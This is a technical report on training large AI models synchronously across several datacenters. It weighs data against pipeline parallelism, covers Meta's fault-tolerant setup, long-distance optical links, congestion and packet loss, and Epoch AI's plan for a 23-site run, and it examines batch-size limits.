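A step has a forward pass, in which the chips make predictions, and a backward pass, in which they compute the gradient of each layer, from the last to the first. Suppose the forward pass takes two seconds and the backward pass four. During the backward pass, the chips finish one layer's gradient every 0.04 seconds, and the link takes about 0.032 seconds to send it, so each gradient is sent before the next is ready. Only the gradient of layer 1, which the chips finish last, is sent after the computation ends, so the step takes 6.03 seconds.

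If the link's speed is halved to 1 terabit per second, each layer's gradient takes 0.065 seconds to send, and a queue builds up. The last gradient arrives about 2.5 seconds after the backward pass has finished, so the step takes about 8.5 seconds. That is still shorter than the 12.5 seconds it would take without overlap, but the slowdown is now large. The threshold is fairly sharp. A link that can carry the whole gradient within the backward pass adds almost no time, while a slower one lengthens the step by however much the transfer overruns.

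Meta's software uses fully sharded data parallelism, in which each group of chips stores only a share of the weights, fetches the rest one layer at a time and discards them after use. The chips fetch the next layer's weights while they compute the current layer, and send gradients while they compute the backward pass. Li and colleagues find that only the first layer's communication overlaps with no computation, so they consider data parallelism tolerant of slow, distant links.

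Pipeline traffic is harder to overlap with computation. B can't start on a microbatch until A's activations arrive, so any delay leaves B idle unless it has another microbatch to work on. Transfers that do overlap with computation can still run into other traffic at the far end. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, 2026) proposes extra buffering in the network to address this.

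### Meta's layout and its tests

Meta divides each building into zones. In its runs on 100,000 GPUs, the pipeline crosses between zones, while tensor parallelism, expert parallelism and context parallelism (which splits long passages among chips) stay inside one. Li and colleagues report that the links between buildings are oversubscribed by 3:1 to 8:1 and carried 11.3% of all traffic. The paper describes GPU utilisation as high but gives no figure for it, or for how much faster the same job would have run in one building.

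In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, another team at Meta (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) measured latency between GPUs and found it 7 times higher between racks in one zone than inside a rack, 15 times higher between zones, and 30 times higher between buildings.

Li and colleagues then tested whether data parallelism or the pipeline should be the outermost layer, the one that crosses between buildings. They ran some of the tests on real GPUs and simulated the others.

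| Model | Where it ran | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 17 billion weights, 176 passages per batch | Testbed: 64 GPUs in emulated buildings | Data parallelism outermost 28% faster at 1:16 oversubscription |
| Same model, smaller batches | Same testbed | Gap closes at 88 passages; pipeline outermost faster below that |
| Mixture of experts, 40 billion weights, 128 experts | Testbed: 128 GPUs in two clusters | Pipeline outermost 49% faster at 1:16 |
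| Dense production workload | Simulation: 100,000 GPUs | Pipeline outermost up to 6.6% slower at four times the usual oversubscription |
| Mixture of experts, up to 128 experts | Simulation: 8,000 GPUs in two buildings | Less bandwidth slows data parallelism much more than the pipeline |

The percentages are probably reductions in step time, because the paper elsewhere equates a speedup of about 54% with a 2.19-fold ratio. If so, each step of the 128-expert model took about half as long with the pipeline outermost.

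None of the testbed runs used a frontier-sized model. For the dense model, the team used software on a research cluster to cap the bandwidth between GPUs assigned to different simulated buildings. For the mixture of experts, it used two real clusters joined by 48 links and switched off 44 of the links to reach a ratio of sixteen to one. The 100,000-GPU and 8,000-GPU results come from Meta's network simulator, which used records of production jobs.

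The number of weights in a layer explains most of the reversal between dense models and mixtures of experts. Li and colleagues count about 4H² + 3HF weights in a dense layer, where H is the number of activations per token and F is the width of the layer's inner network. In a mixture-of-experts layer, the second term becomes 3H × Fₑ × E, where Fₑ is the width of one expert and E is the number of experts. Data parallelism sends a gradient for every weight, so its traffic grows almost in line with E. The pipeline sends only the activations, whose number doesn't depend on E. When the team raised the number of experts from 16 to 128 and changed nothing else, the step time grew faster with data parallelism outermost, as expected from the formula.

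The two testbed models are harder to compare because their tests used different settings. The mixture-of-experts test used 64 passages per batch and chunks of two layers, while the dense test used 176 passages and chunks of one layer. The smaller batch and larger chunks both reduce the pipeline's traffic, so the number of experts isn't the only reason the pipeline did better. When Li and colleagues later reran the dense model with the small batch of a production job, that change alone made the pipeline the better choice on an oversubscribed network. Their configuration, which also used larger microbatches and chunks, cut the time per step by up to 64.62% compared with Meta's standard one.

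A frontier run uses much larger batches than any of these tests. Li and colleagues say the largest useful batch for recent models is usually tens of millions of tokens. A dense model like Llama 3 405B breaks even in that range, at 24.8 million tokens, but a model like DeepSeek-V3 breaks even at 95.6 million, so for it a pipeline that crosses the link once would usually send less data. But a production pipeline may cross many times. Meta's preferred schedule, DoraPP, assigns layers to groups of chips in rotation, and in the simulated 100,000-GPU job it assigned one layer at a time. That pipeline would cross the link hundreds of times per step if it were split between buildings.

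Meta also tested a V-shaped schedule that crosses between buildings less often. It splits the backward pass into two calculations. The first produces the gradients of a layer's inputs, which the previous group of chips is waiting for. The second produces the gradients of the layer's own weights, which aren't needed until the end of the step. The chips do the first calculation at once and leave the second for when they would otherwise be idle. The V-shaped schedule needs more computation than DoraPP, so it was slower in the 17-billion-weight test when bandwidth was plentiful, but it became faster than DoraPP once oversubscription exceeded about eight to one.

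The team built an optimiser that searches all these choices together. On the simulated 100,000-GPU job it found improvements of 1% to 8%, mainly by using fewer pipeline stages inside the buildings. It left data parallelism outermost, so Meta's engineers had apparently already made the right choice there for that workload. The optimiser's much larger gains came from small tests with very slow links, which Meta's standard configuration was not designed for.

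### The case for a pipeline between sites

*CrossPipe*, a paper from ETH Zürich, relies mainly on a simulation of Llama 3 405B training across two sites. With a link of 4 gigabytes per second, the pipeline was 3.05 times as fast as data parallelism. The advantage shrank as bandwidth grew, and became negligible beyond 1,024 gigabytes per second. At 64 gigabytes per second, training with the pipeline was 1.3 times slower than in a single datacenter. Adding between 4 and 128 milliseconds of latency made little difference, because each stage took about 109 milliseconds to process a microbatch and much of the delay could overlap with that work.

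*CrossPipe*'s simulation assumed that data-parallel traffic did not overlap with computation. Meta's production software does overlap them, and in the two-building example this removed nearly all of a 3.2-second delay. Overlap weakens *CrossPipe*'s conclusion more on faster links. At 4 gigabytes per second, sending 812 gigabytes takes more than three minutes, so overlapping a few seconds of that with computation would barely help data parallelism. At several hundred gigabytes per second, most of the transfer could overlap with computation, and the pipeline's advantage might disappear. *CrossPipe*'s conclusion is therefore stronger for rented cloud connections than for the dedicated links that large developers build.

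*CrossPipe* also supports its case with a ratio that overstates the pipeline's advantage. It finds that the gradient is 23.6 times as large as the activations the pipeline has to send for Llama 3 405B, and 182 times as large for DeepSeek-V3. But those activations come from only one microbatch per copy of the model. In the simulated run, each copy processes 32 microbatches per step, and over the whole step the gradient is only about 1.5 times as large as the activations.

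The paper's work on scheduling holds up better. In the most common simple schedule, each group of chips alternates between a forward pass on one microbatch and a backward pass on an earlier one. If a result from the other site arrives late, the chips sit idle, and the delay carries over to the next microbatches. The distance between sites can therefore delay a step with many microbatches many times. *CrossPipe* reorders the work to suit the measured delays and lets chips start more microbatches if they have enough memory.

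The researchers tested the new schedules by training models on the Alps supercomputer with artificial delays on some connections. The schedules cut the time per step by up to 33.6% compared with ordinary pipeline schedules, or 21.9% when the ordinary schedules also used better communication software. With twice the memory for activations and a larger batch, one new schedule took 0.115 seconds per microbatch under high latency, about the same as an ordinary schedule with no delay (0.118 seconds). Low bandwidth was harder to overcome. When latency and transfer time were each twice as long as the forward computation, the best time was 0.145 seconds.

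Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GeoPipe*, tested a similar idea on 64 of Huawei's Ascend chips, spread over three sites and joined by 120 km of optical links. Tensor parallelism stayed inside each server, and only pipeline traffic travelled between sites. Their method gives the chips a head start of extra forward passes at the beginning of each step, so that they always have another microbatch to work on while they wait. The delay it can hide is

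hidden delay = ΔN × (T_F + T_B) / 2

where ΔN is the number of extra forward passes, and T_F and T_B are the times for one forward and one backward pass. If a forward pass takes 40 milliseconds and a backward pass 80, each extra microbatch hides 60 milliseconds. The chips have to store the activations of every microbatch they have started until its backward pass, so their memory sets the limit on ΔN.

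The method reduced the share of time chips sat idle by up to 78.91%, but shortened the average step by only about 9.1%. If both figures come from the same test, the chips were originally idle for about 12% of each step. Dai and colleagues compared their pipeline only with the simple alternating schedule. They left data parallelism between sites out of the study, so their results don't show whether it or pipeline parallelism should cross the longer links.

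In a pipeline between sites, each building also holds only its own layers, whereas with data parallelism the complete set of weights passes through every building at each step. Dai and colleagues see this as a benefit for companies with confidential data. A company could keep the first and last layers, which handle the data directly, on its own premises and rent chips elsewhere for the layers in between.

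### Keeping the run going when chips fail

Data parallelism between buildings also lets the remaining copies of the model keep training if one stops working, much as Google's healthy chips did in the Gemini 2.5 run.

Salpekar and colleagues report that Meta lost only 3–5% of its time to failures on 32,000 GPUs, even though each failure stopped the whole run. On 100,000 GPUs they expected a failure every 18 minutes, and restarting took up to 10 minutes, which could leave as little as 8 of every 18 minutes (44%) for training. Restarting also takes longer as the cluster grows. Setting up the communication software alone took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000.

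One approach divides the run into complete copies of the model, each small enough to fit inside one building. In one large test, 12 copies, each using 8,192 GPUs, ran across four buildings. Each GPU exchanges gradients only with the GPUs in the same position in the other copies. These GPUs form a ring, which limits how many transfers compete for the links between buildings. The exchange overlaps with the backward pass.

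When a GPU fails, the system removes its copy of the model and the other 11 continue, so each step processes a little less data until the missing copy returns. The team had to write its own all-reduce software for this because Nvidia's standard library requires a fixed list of participants.

Getting the copy back in is harder, because the weights change about every 20 seconds while it recovers. Suppose the healthy copies are about to start step 100. While they work on that step, the returning copy downloads the weights from the end of step 99 from one of them. At the end of step 100 it joins the all-reduce and contributes a gradient of all zeros, which leaves the sum unchanged. It receives the same total as the others and applies the same correction to the same weights, so all 12 copies are identical when step 101 begins.

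Meta tested the full system once, on about 98,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues shut down one copy, and the run stalled for about three minutes. The timeout for detecting the failure took one minute of that, and a software bug and a feature that smooths the cluster's power use each added 45 seconds. The run then continued on the other 11 copies at the same speed per GPU as before. When the missing copy rejoined, the run stalled for another 100 seconds.

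Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this raises the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%. Their printed formula mistakenly multiplies by 11/18, but 11/12, the share of copies still working, gives the stated result. The 80% assumes stalls totaling three minutes, but the two they measured add up to nearly five, which would give about 72%. Getting down to about three minutes depends on two fixes that Meta had not yet tested at full scale.

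The team also tested whether the missing data harms the model. On 256 GPUs, it trained models with three billion active weights on 500 billion tokens and repeatedly removed copies. Quality fluctuated for a while after each failure but ended up indistinguishable from that of an uninterrupted run. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that they are extrapolating from a small experiment, since repeating a full-scale run just to compare the results would be too expensive.

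The large test removed only one of the 12 copies, whereas a power cut at one building would take out three if the copies were spread evenly. The small experiment did include three simultaneous failures, and training fluctuated more but recovered in the same way. Meta's approach therefore partly answers the objection that every additional site is another way for the whole run to stop.

A pipeline split between buildings wouldn't offer the same protection, because losing a building would leave the model without some of its layers. Researchers have built systems that rearrange a pipeline after a failure, but Salpekar and colleagues point out that these systems have not accounted for the delays and limited bandwidth between datacenters.

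## What links the campuses, and what goes wrong on the links?

In the two-building example, the link ran at 2 terabits per second and delivered everything sent over it. A real link between campuses consists of switches, lasers, amplifiers and optical fiber, most of it technology that telephone and internet companies have used for decades. That technology handles the traffic pattern of AI training badly, and most of the problems get worse as the link gets longer.

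### From one chip to another

Suppose a chip on campus A sends part of a gradient to a chip on campus B, 100 km away. The data leaves the server through a network port, which on recent machines carries 400 or 800 gigabits per second. It then passes up through several layers of switches. In Meta's buildings, as Li and colleagues describe them, one layer serves the racks, a second joins the racks of a zone and a third joins the zones. For Prometheus, Meta added the backend aggregation layer above these to join the networks of different buildings.

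Up to this point the fibres are short, and each carries only one or a few streams of light. That would waste the capacity of a 100 km cable, so equipment at the edge of the campus puts many streams on one fibre, each at a slightly different wavelength. The light fades as it travels, so engineers typically place an amplifier about every 80 km to boost all the wavelengths together. A route as long as the one between Microsoft's Fairwater sites therefore needs a dozen or more amplifier huts, each with its own power supply. At campus B, similar equipment separates the wavelengths, and the data passes through the switches to the receiving chip.

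A link uses fibres in pairs, one for each direction. Current systems carry some tens of terabits per second on each pair. A wavelength that carries 800 gigabits per second takes up roughly 150 gigahertz of spectrum. Ordinary amplifiers cover a band about 4,800 gigahertz wide, which has room for 32 such wavelengths, or 25.6 terabits per second. Equipment that also uses a second band roughly doubles this capacity, but on very long routes each wavelength may have to carry less data per second.

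The simplest way to get such a link is to rent capacity from a company that owns the fibre and runs the equipment. A developer can also lease unused strands in someone else's cable (dark fibre) and attach its own optical equipment. This takes more work upfront, but the developer can then add wavelengths whenever it likes. Laying a new cable takes longest because it needs trenches and permits.

*How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026) describes a connection that Google sells in steps of 3.2 terabits per second, mainly so that customers can bring training data into its datacenters. In the paper's example, moving a petabyte of data takes 22.2 hours at 100 gigabits per second and 0.7 hours at 3.2 terabits per second. At the higher speed, sending the gradient of Llama 3.1 405B would take about two seconds, well within the model's six-second training step.

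The largest developers want far more than this. The table converts some published capacities into fibre pairs at 25.6 terabits per second each.

| Link | Capacity | Fibre pairs |
|---|---|---|
| WhiteFiber's two sites | 111.2 terabits per second | 5 |
| Meta, between two regions, lower figure | 16 petabits per second | 625 |
| Meta, between two regions, upper figure | 48 petabits per second | 1,875 |

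Meta's figures may count both directions, which would halve the number of pairs. Even then, many existing long-distance cables hold only a few hundred strands, so a developer is unlikely to find 600 or more idle on the route it wants. A developer can lease five pairs, but someone usually has to lay new cable to supply hundreds.

### The named systems

Meta has published the most detail. It builds its aggregation layer from switches with up to 432 ports of 800 gigabits per second, or about 346 terabits per second each. A link carrying 16 petabits per second would need 47 of these switches at each end, even with every port in use. Connections from the building networks to this layer are typically oversubscribed about 4.5 to one, while the ratio between regions varies with the site. Meta also encrypts the traffic between regions.

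At 16 petabits per second, the Llama gradient would cross in less than half a millisecond, so Meta can't have sized this layer just to send one gradient per step. It probably wants to run several jobs at once and to be able to send more demanding traffic between buildings if training a model requires it.

Meta connects the regions in one of two ways. Each switch can link to a single partner in the other region, which is easy to manage, but one failure then removes a whole block of capacity. Or each switch can spread its links over several partners, so a failure takes a little capacity from every path. Meta chooses based on the size of the site and the fibre available.

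Microsoft did not give the capacity of its AI network when it announced the link between its Fairwater sites. It described the network mostly by the 120,000 "fiber miles" it had added in a year. Network operators usually count each strand separately in such figures. If Microsoft does too, that fibre would be enough for only about 170 strands, or 85 pairs, along a single 700-mile route, and Microsoft spread it across the country. Microsoft also says it changed how traffic moves. Previously, all traffic had to use the network that joins the racks, regardless of its requirements, but engineers can now choose between networks within a site and between sites.

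Google's Virgo is mainly a network for one very large cluster, though it appears in news about linked datacenters. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric*, claim that it can link 134,000 of Google's newest training chips with 47 petabits per second and no oversubscription. Meta's upper figure is close to that, but it measures capacity between regions rather than inside one network. They say separate sites are joined by Jupiter, an older Google network that also connects the chips to storage.

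A month later, Koley and Singh wrote that Virgo can also expand across several datacenters. The two accounts would be consistent if Virgo joins neighbouring buildings and other networks join the campuses, though neither includes a distance. Koley and Singh claim that Google's system scales almost perfectly to a million chips in one logical cluster, but they published no test of this. They also describe dividing the long-distance network that links Google's campuses into independent parts, each with its own control system, so that a fault in one doesn't spread to the others.

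Nvidia sells its version, Spectrum-XGS, to other companies. Announced in August 2025, it extends Nvidia's Ethernet switches and network cards to links between datacenters. Nvidia says the system adjusts its congestion control to the length of the link and nearly doubles the speed of Nvidia's communication library between sites.

The networking company DriveNets (2026) announced in July that it had linked two datacenters 52 miles (84 km) apart, both belonging to WhiteFiber, an AI cloud provider. It claims 111.2 terabits per second, no packet loss and a guaranteed latency of 0.9 milliseconds. A signal takes about 0.42 milliseconds to cover 84 km of fibre, so the 0.9 figure is probably for a round trip, unless the cable takes a long detour. The bandwidth is ample for a synchronous run, since the Llama gradient would cross in 0.06 seconds.

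DriveNets calls this the first commercial deployment of its kind, although Microsoft had announced a much longer link eight months earlier. The test DriveNets describes compared two racks at one site with two racks at different sites. That is a reasonable check of the network, but it is much smaller than a training run that fills both datacenters, and the announcement includes no training result.

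### Bursts and collisions

Ordinary internet traffic consists of many small transfers that start at different times, so their peaks tend to even out. In synchronous training, thousands of chips finish the same calculation at nearly the same moment and all start sending. Siman-Tov and Singh show bursts that last less than a millisecond and run at the full speed of the port. Koley and Singh point out that monitoring systems that take a reading every 30 seconds usually miss these bursts.

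The traffic is also hard to spread evenly. Slides from Meta (2025) describe it as a few extremely large, continuous flows. Switches usually pick a path for each flow by hashing, which computes a number from the addresses in its packets. If four flows choose at random among four equal paths, the chance that each gets its own path is 4!/4⁴, or about 9%. With thousands of small flows the differences average out, but with four large ones some paths are congested while others sit idle. *ScaleAcross* (Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse case, in which separate connections between the same two chips receive identical addresses and so always share a path.

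Packet spraying avoids this by sending the packets of each flow over all the paths. Packets then arrive out of order, and the network card has to keep track of the ones still on their way. Li and colleagues note that one widely used Nvidia card can track at most 512 packets per connection, about 2 megabytes. The sender has to stop there until it hears that some have arrived. Over a link with a delay of 1 millisecond, this limits each connection to

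2 megabytes / 1 millisecond = 16 gigabits per second

so a 400-gigabit port would need 25 connections to stay busy. In their simulations, spraying beat hashing at a delay of 50 microseconds. At 1 millisecond it was up to 11.44% slower when each pair of chips used four connections or fewer. The better method between neighbouring buildings can therefore be the worse one between regions.

### Slow warnings

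A switch stores packets in a buffer when they arrive faster than it can forward them, and discards new packets once the buffer is full. Networks have two main ways to prevent this, and both depend on a message reaching the sender in time.

The first is a pause signal, which the switch sends back when its buffer is nearly full. While the signal travels, the sender keeps transmitting, and the data already on the fibre keeps arriving. The switch needs enough free buffer for all of it:

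buffer = link speed × round-trip time

A 400-gigabit link over 1,000 km has a round trip of 10 milliseconds and needs a 500-megabyte buffer. At 100 km it needs 50 megabytes. Scazzariello and colleagues also give the 500-megabyte figure, and they model an ordinary switch as having 64 megabytes for all its ports together. Meta therefore uses switches with much deeper buffers between its regions. These switches cost more and use more power, and Meta has to size them for the worst collision.

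The second method signals senders to slow down before the buffer fills. The switch marks packets when its queue grows, the receiver reports the marks, and the sender reduces its speed. Inside a building this takes microseconds. Over 1,000 km the signal reaches the sender roughly 10 milliseconds late, when the burst that caused the queue may already have ended and slowing down no longer helps.

Meta had switched this method off in its 100,000-GPU runs, relying on deep buffers and on its communication software to limit how much the chips send at once. Li and colleagues simulated training with and without the method over longer links. When the links between buildings had a quarter of their usual relative capacity, the method made no real difference. At an eighth, training ran 0.89% faster without it at a delay of 100 microseconds, and 1.52% faster at 1 millisecond. The simulation included only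 one job, and Li and colleagues expect larger differences where several jobs share the network.

The links between Meta's buildings had little congestion. Switches marked fewer than 0.01% of the packets sent between buildings as having met congestion, against 0.05% of those sent within a building. But the buildings were probably only about 10 km apart, and the training software had scheduled most of the transfers to overlap with computation.

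### Lost packets

Li and colleagues report that packet loss between Meta's regions is more than 20 times as high as inside a building, but they don't publish the rates. They cite earlier work that found losses of 0.1% to 10% on geographically dispersed networks in general. Losses that high would be disastrous for training, but Meta's private links probably lose far fewer packets.

The damage from a lost packet depends on how the network recovers. AI clusters mostly use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards write directly into another machine's memory. Its usual recovery method is go-back-N. If packet 1,000 goes missing, the receiver discards every packet after it, and the sender starts again from 1,000. Engineers designed this for short cables, where very little data is in transit at any moment.

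Let p be the share of packets lost and W the number of packets the sender transmits during one round trip. Each loss wastes about W packets, so the useful share of the link is roughly

1 / (1 + pW)

On a 400-gigabit link with 4-kilobyte packets and a loss rate of 0.02%, the share of time spent on useful work falls as distance grows. Inside a building, with a round trip of 40 microseconds, W (the number of packets sent per round trip) is about 490 and the link does useful work 91% of the time. Over 100 km, with a round trip of 1 millisecond, W is about 12,200 and the useful share drops to 29%. If the loss rate also rises with distance, as it does at Meta, the gap is wider.

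A training run slows down by less than that, because chips can compute while the network resends lost data. Li and colleagues simulated a dense model on 100,000 GPUs and raised the delay between buildings from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond, with and without data loss.

| Arrangement between buildings | Longer step, no packets lost | Longer step, 0.02% lost |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 7% | 30% |
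| Pipeline | 10% | 93% |

The pipeline suffers more because less of its traffic overlaps with computation. This further supports Meta's arrangement, at least for dense models on links that lose packets.

A better recovery method is selective retransmission, in which the sender repeats only the missing packets, although identifying them still takes a round trip. Another is to send spare data in advance. If the sender adds to every ten packets an eleventh that combines them all, the receiver can rebuild any one missing packet without a retransmission. This adds 10% to the traffic. Li and colleagues suggest considering such methods for distances beyond about 20 km, so a network designed for neighbouring buildings may need new recovery methods before it can connect two cities.

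A broken cable or failed switch stops all traffic on a path at once. Inam and colleagues note that standard routing software can take several seconds to detect a break and move traffic to another route, about as long as a training step. They propose adding a protocol that detects failures within milliseconds, but they tested their design only on an emulated network.

### Storing packets at the destination

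A packet can also cross 1,000 km of fibre and then be lost inside the destination datacenter. Scazzariello and colleagues, some of whom work at Nvidia, designed a system called SPILLWAY to deal with this.

Packets can be lost when gradients from the other site arrive while local chips are exchanging data, such as the tokens that expert parallelism sends between chips. Engineers usually give the local traffic priority because the chips are waiting for it. In one simulation, two sites had 32 GPUs each, with a one-way delay of 5 milliseconds between them. A 250-megabyte transfer reached the second site during a local exchange of 4 gigabytes. The switch's buffer overflowed, and the network lost about 91% of the transfer's packets. The local exchange finished after around 10 milliseconds, but the sender had to repeat most of the transfer over the long link, so the transfer took 32.5 milliseconds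 instead of an ideal 19.8.

SPILLWAY keeps these packets at the destination. When a switch is about to discard a packet from the long link, it instead forwards the packet to a storage node at the edge of the site, which can be an ordinary server or a network card with its own memory. The node waits until no new packets have arrived for 30 microseconds and then sends one stored packet as a probe. If the probe bounces back, the chip's port is still busy and the node waits again. Otherwise it sends a half-sized burst and then returns to full speed.

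Sixteen transfers of 400 gigabits per second, blocked for 5 milliseconds, require 4 gigabytes of storage, and the network card the team used has 16.

The paper's abstract reports a reduction of up to 14% in iteration time (the time per step), but in the evaluation that figure applies only to the last microbatch of a step, when the sites exchange gradients, at a one-way delay of 10 milliseconds. The team estimated by formula that the whole step would be about 5% shorter. Both numbers are based on simulations of a small model.

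The team tested its hardware prototype on single transfers rather than training, using one switch and one storage node on 100-gigabit links, with no long cable. When local bursts lasted 90 milliseconds, transfers took 243 milliseconds on average, about 40% less than the 404 milliseconds for a version that dropped the packets and resent them after a timeout. The test shows that existing equipment can store and release the packets.

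The simulated baseline also used ordinary switches with 64 megabytes of buffer. A developer that has already bought deep-buffer switches, as Meta has, would probably lose fewer packets, and SPILLWAY might save it money on switches rather than time. Scazzariello and colleagues also overstate the benefit when they write that a 5% reduction on more than 100,000 chips saves thousands of GPU-hours per iteration. If an iteration takes 20 seconds, 5% of the time on 100,000 GPUs is about 28 GPU-hours. The saving is still worthwhile, since it adds up to 120,000 GPU-hours over a day.

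The benefit disappeared at a one-way delay of 30 milliseconds, or about 6,000 km of fibre. The chips had already finished their local work and were idle when the remote gradients arrived, so the gradients had nothing to collide with.

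## How far apart can synchronous sites be?

Two sites on opposite sides of a continent can train one model synchronously if the link between them has enough bandwidth and the chips wait for it only a few times per step. If the chips have to wait a thousand times per step, the sites can't be much more than 50 km apart. For most large runs, distance matters far less than bandwidth and the number of waits, but it becomes important when steps are very short.

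### The time budget for one step

In a step that crosses a long link, the chips compute, the signal travels, and the data takes some time to pass through the link. If none of this overlaps,

step time = C + (k × d × 5 microseconds) + G / B

where C is the computing time, d is the length of the fibre in kilometres, and k is the number of times per step that the chips wait for a signal to cross it. G is the number of bits the sites exchange, and B is the bandwidth in bits per second.

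Suppose a step takes 5 seconds to compute and the developer accepts a 5% slowdown, or 250 milliseconds. Even with unlimited bandwidth, the number of waits per step would limit the distance between sites.

| Waits per step | Longest possible fibre |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 km |
| 10 | 5,000 km |
| 100 | 500 km |
| 1,000 | 50 km |
| 10,000 | 5 km |

The Earth's circumference is about 40,000 km, so chips that wait only once could be anywhere.

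On a real link, transmitting the data usually takes much longer than the signal takes to travel between sites. In the two-building example, sending one gradient took as long as a signal would take to travel through 650,000 km of fibre.

### A 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites

Epoch AI's 2025 report uses a budget like this to plan a training run 100 times larger than Grok 4's, the largest at the time. The plan would put new datacenters next to 23 existing gas plants in the eastern US, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connect them in a ring with 4,800 km of fibre. Together the datacenters would hold about 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% of their peak speed, the GPUs could perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days.

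The hypothetical model is a mixture of experts with 72 trillion weights, 4 trillion of which are used for each token, and it trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI assumed all the computing goes into pretraining because this is the hardest case, though a real developer would probably use much of it for reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Each batch contains 1.1 billion tokens, so the run has about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, each step must take about 4.8 seconds.
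2. A 5% slowdown allows about 240 milliseconds per step for communication.
3. The sites exchange gradients around the ring, with each site responsible for adding up one part. Partial sums travel to that site from both directions, and the total travels back out the same way. Each of these journeys covers half the ring, so the whole exchange takes as long as one full circuit, or 24 milliseconds. The switching equipment at all 23 sites adds less than one millisecond.
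4. At 16 bits per weight, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits. A link of 6 petabits per second can send it in about 190 milliseconds.

The exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, which would add four to five days to the run. Signal travel time accounts for only a ninth of those 220 milliseconds. If all 23 sites were next door to each other, with the same links, the exchange would still take 190 milliseconds.

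Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million. Burying the cable costs about $53,000 per kilometre and the fibre about $6,700, or roughly $290 million for the ring. Switches add another $120 million. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the racks of GPUs about $150 billion, so the network adds less than 0.2% to the total cost.

The true cost is probably several times higher. The estimate doesn't list transceivers, which contain the laser and receiver at each end of a wavelength. At 800 gigabits per second per wavelength, the ring would need about 345,000 of them, which would cost about $3.5 billion at an assumed price of $10,000 each. Epoch AI also left out amplifiers, which it expected to cost $500 to $1,000 per kilometre. With one amplifier hut every 80 km, that is $40,000 to $80,000 per hut, which seems low for boosting 240 fibres. But even a $5 billion network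 would add only about 2% to the cost of the buildings and GPUs, so the conclusion still holds.

Some of the other assumptions make the task harder than necessary. A dense model with 4 trillion weights would take about as much computing to train as the assumed model, but its gradient would cross the same link in 11 milliseconds instead of 190. The calculation also assumes that the chips stop computing while they exchange gradients. If the backward pass takes two-thirds of the step, as in the two-building example, a link of about 0.4 petabits per second could send almost the whole gradient during that pass.

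The network also has to be reliable. Epoch AI allowed for about one retransmission per step, which would be very optimistic if the links lost packets at the rates Li and colleagues simulated.

### How large can the batch be?

The most questionable assumption is the batch of 1.1 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was 63 million. If the 10-gigawatt run used batches of that size, each step would take 0.27 seconds to compute, and the 5% allowance would shrink to 14 milliseconds. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to go round the ring, so no amount of bandwidth could meet the target without overlapping communication with computation.

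Developers can't simply increase the batch to lengthen the steps. A bigger batch measures more accurately how the weights should change, but each additional token adds less information than the last. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained hundreds of small models to measure this effect. They fitted their results to an existing formula:

tokens needed = fewest possible × (1 + batch / critical batch)

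The critical batch is the batch size at which a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens. It grew with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens, and Epoch AI extended that trend to estimate a critical batch of 1.1 billion.

The plan's long steps therefore require a lot of extra computing. By the formula, a run at the critical batch size uses half its computing to make up for the large batch, far more than the 5% it spends on communication. The table shows how the total time would change with smaller batches on the same network, assuming a critical batch of 1.1 billion tokens and an exchange time of 220 milliseconds. A total of 1 represents a run that uses the fewest possible tokens and exchanges gradients instantly.

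| Batch (tokens) | Computing time per step | Added by the exchange | Extra tokens | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 4.8 s | 5% | 100% | 2.09 |
| 550 million | 2.4 s | 9% | 50% | 1.64 |
| 275 million | 1.2 s | 19% | 25% | 1.48 |
| 110 million | 0.48 s | 46% | 10% | 1.61 |
| 63 million | 0.27 s | 81% | 6% | 1.91 |

A developer would do better with a batch about a quarter as large, even though the exchange would then add 19% to each step. The 5% target makes the network's effect on training time look small partly because it doesn't count the time lost to the larger batch. A single campus faces the same trade-off, but faster exchanges would let it use smaller batches. If these formulas hold, the distributed run could take up to 48% longer than an ideal one on a single campus.

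Sending the gradient during the backward pass would remove most of this penalty. With a batch of 110 million tokens, the backward pass takes about 0.32 seconds, which is long enough. The chips would then wait only for the last layer's gradient to go round the ring, which takes 24 milliseconds, or 5% of the step. The total would fall to about 1.16, and most of the remaining communication overhead would come from distance.

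All of this relies on a very long extrapolation. The largest model that Bergsma and colleagues trained had 3.3 billion weights and saw about 100 billion tokens, while Epoch AI's imagined run has 20,000 times as many. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, compares four published formulas for the batch size that produces the best model from a fixed number of tokens. For 2,000 trillion tokens, they give very different answers:

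- A formula from DeepSeek gives about 2.9 billion tokens.
- Two formulas fitted to the same set of training runs give a little over 300 million.
- The formula from Bergsma and colleagues gives about 45 million if each passage is 2,048 tokens long, or 180 million if it is 8,192.

Schaipp also finds that developers can vary the batch size over roughly a fourfold range and waste no more than 5% of their computing. If the best size is 310 million, the upper end would be around 620 million, a little over half of Epoch AI's figure. Steps would then take 2.7 seconds, and the network would need about 10.5 petabits per second to stay within the 5% allowance. At Epoch AI's prices, that network would cost about $520 million instead of $410 million. But by the formula from Bergsma and colleagues, the same batch would need 56% more tokens than the minimum, so the two approaches give very different estimates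 of how much computing a large batch wastes.

The formula may also be wrong for current models. It implies that the smallest possible batch always uses the fewest tokens, but in practice very small batches make models worse, so the lower rows of the table are the least reliable. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the mechanism behind the critical batch no longer applies in current pretraining.

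Newer training methods may allow larger batches. Bergsma and colleagues used AdamW, a common optimiser, which is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that a newer optimiser, Muon, clearly outperforms AdamW at large batch sizes if the batch starts small and grows early in training. If that holds at frontier scale, developers could use longer steps with fewer extra tokens.
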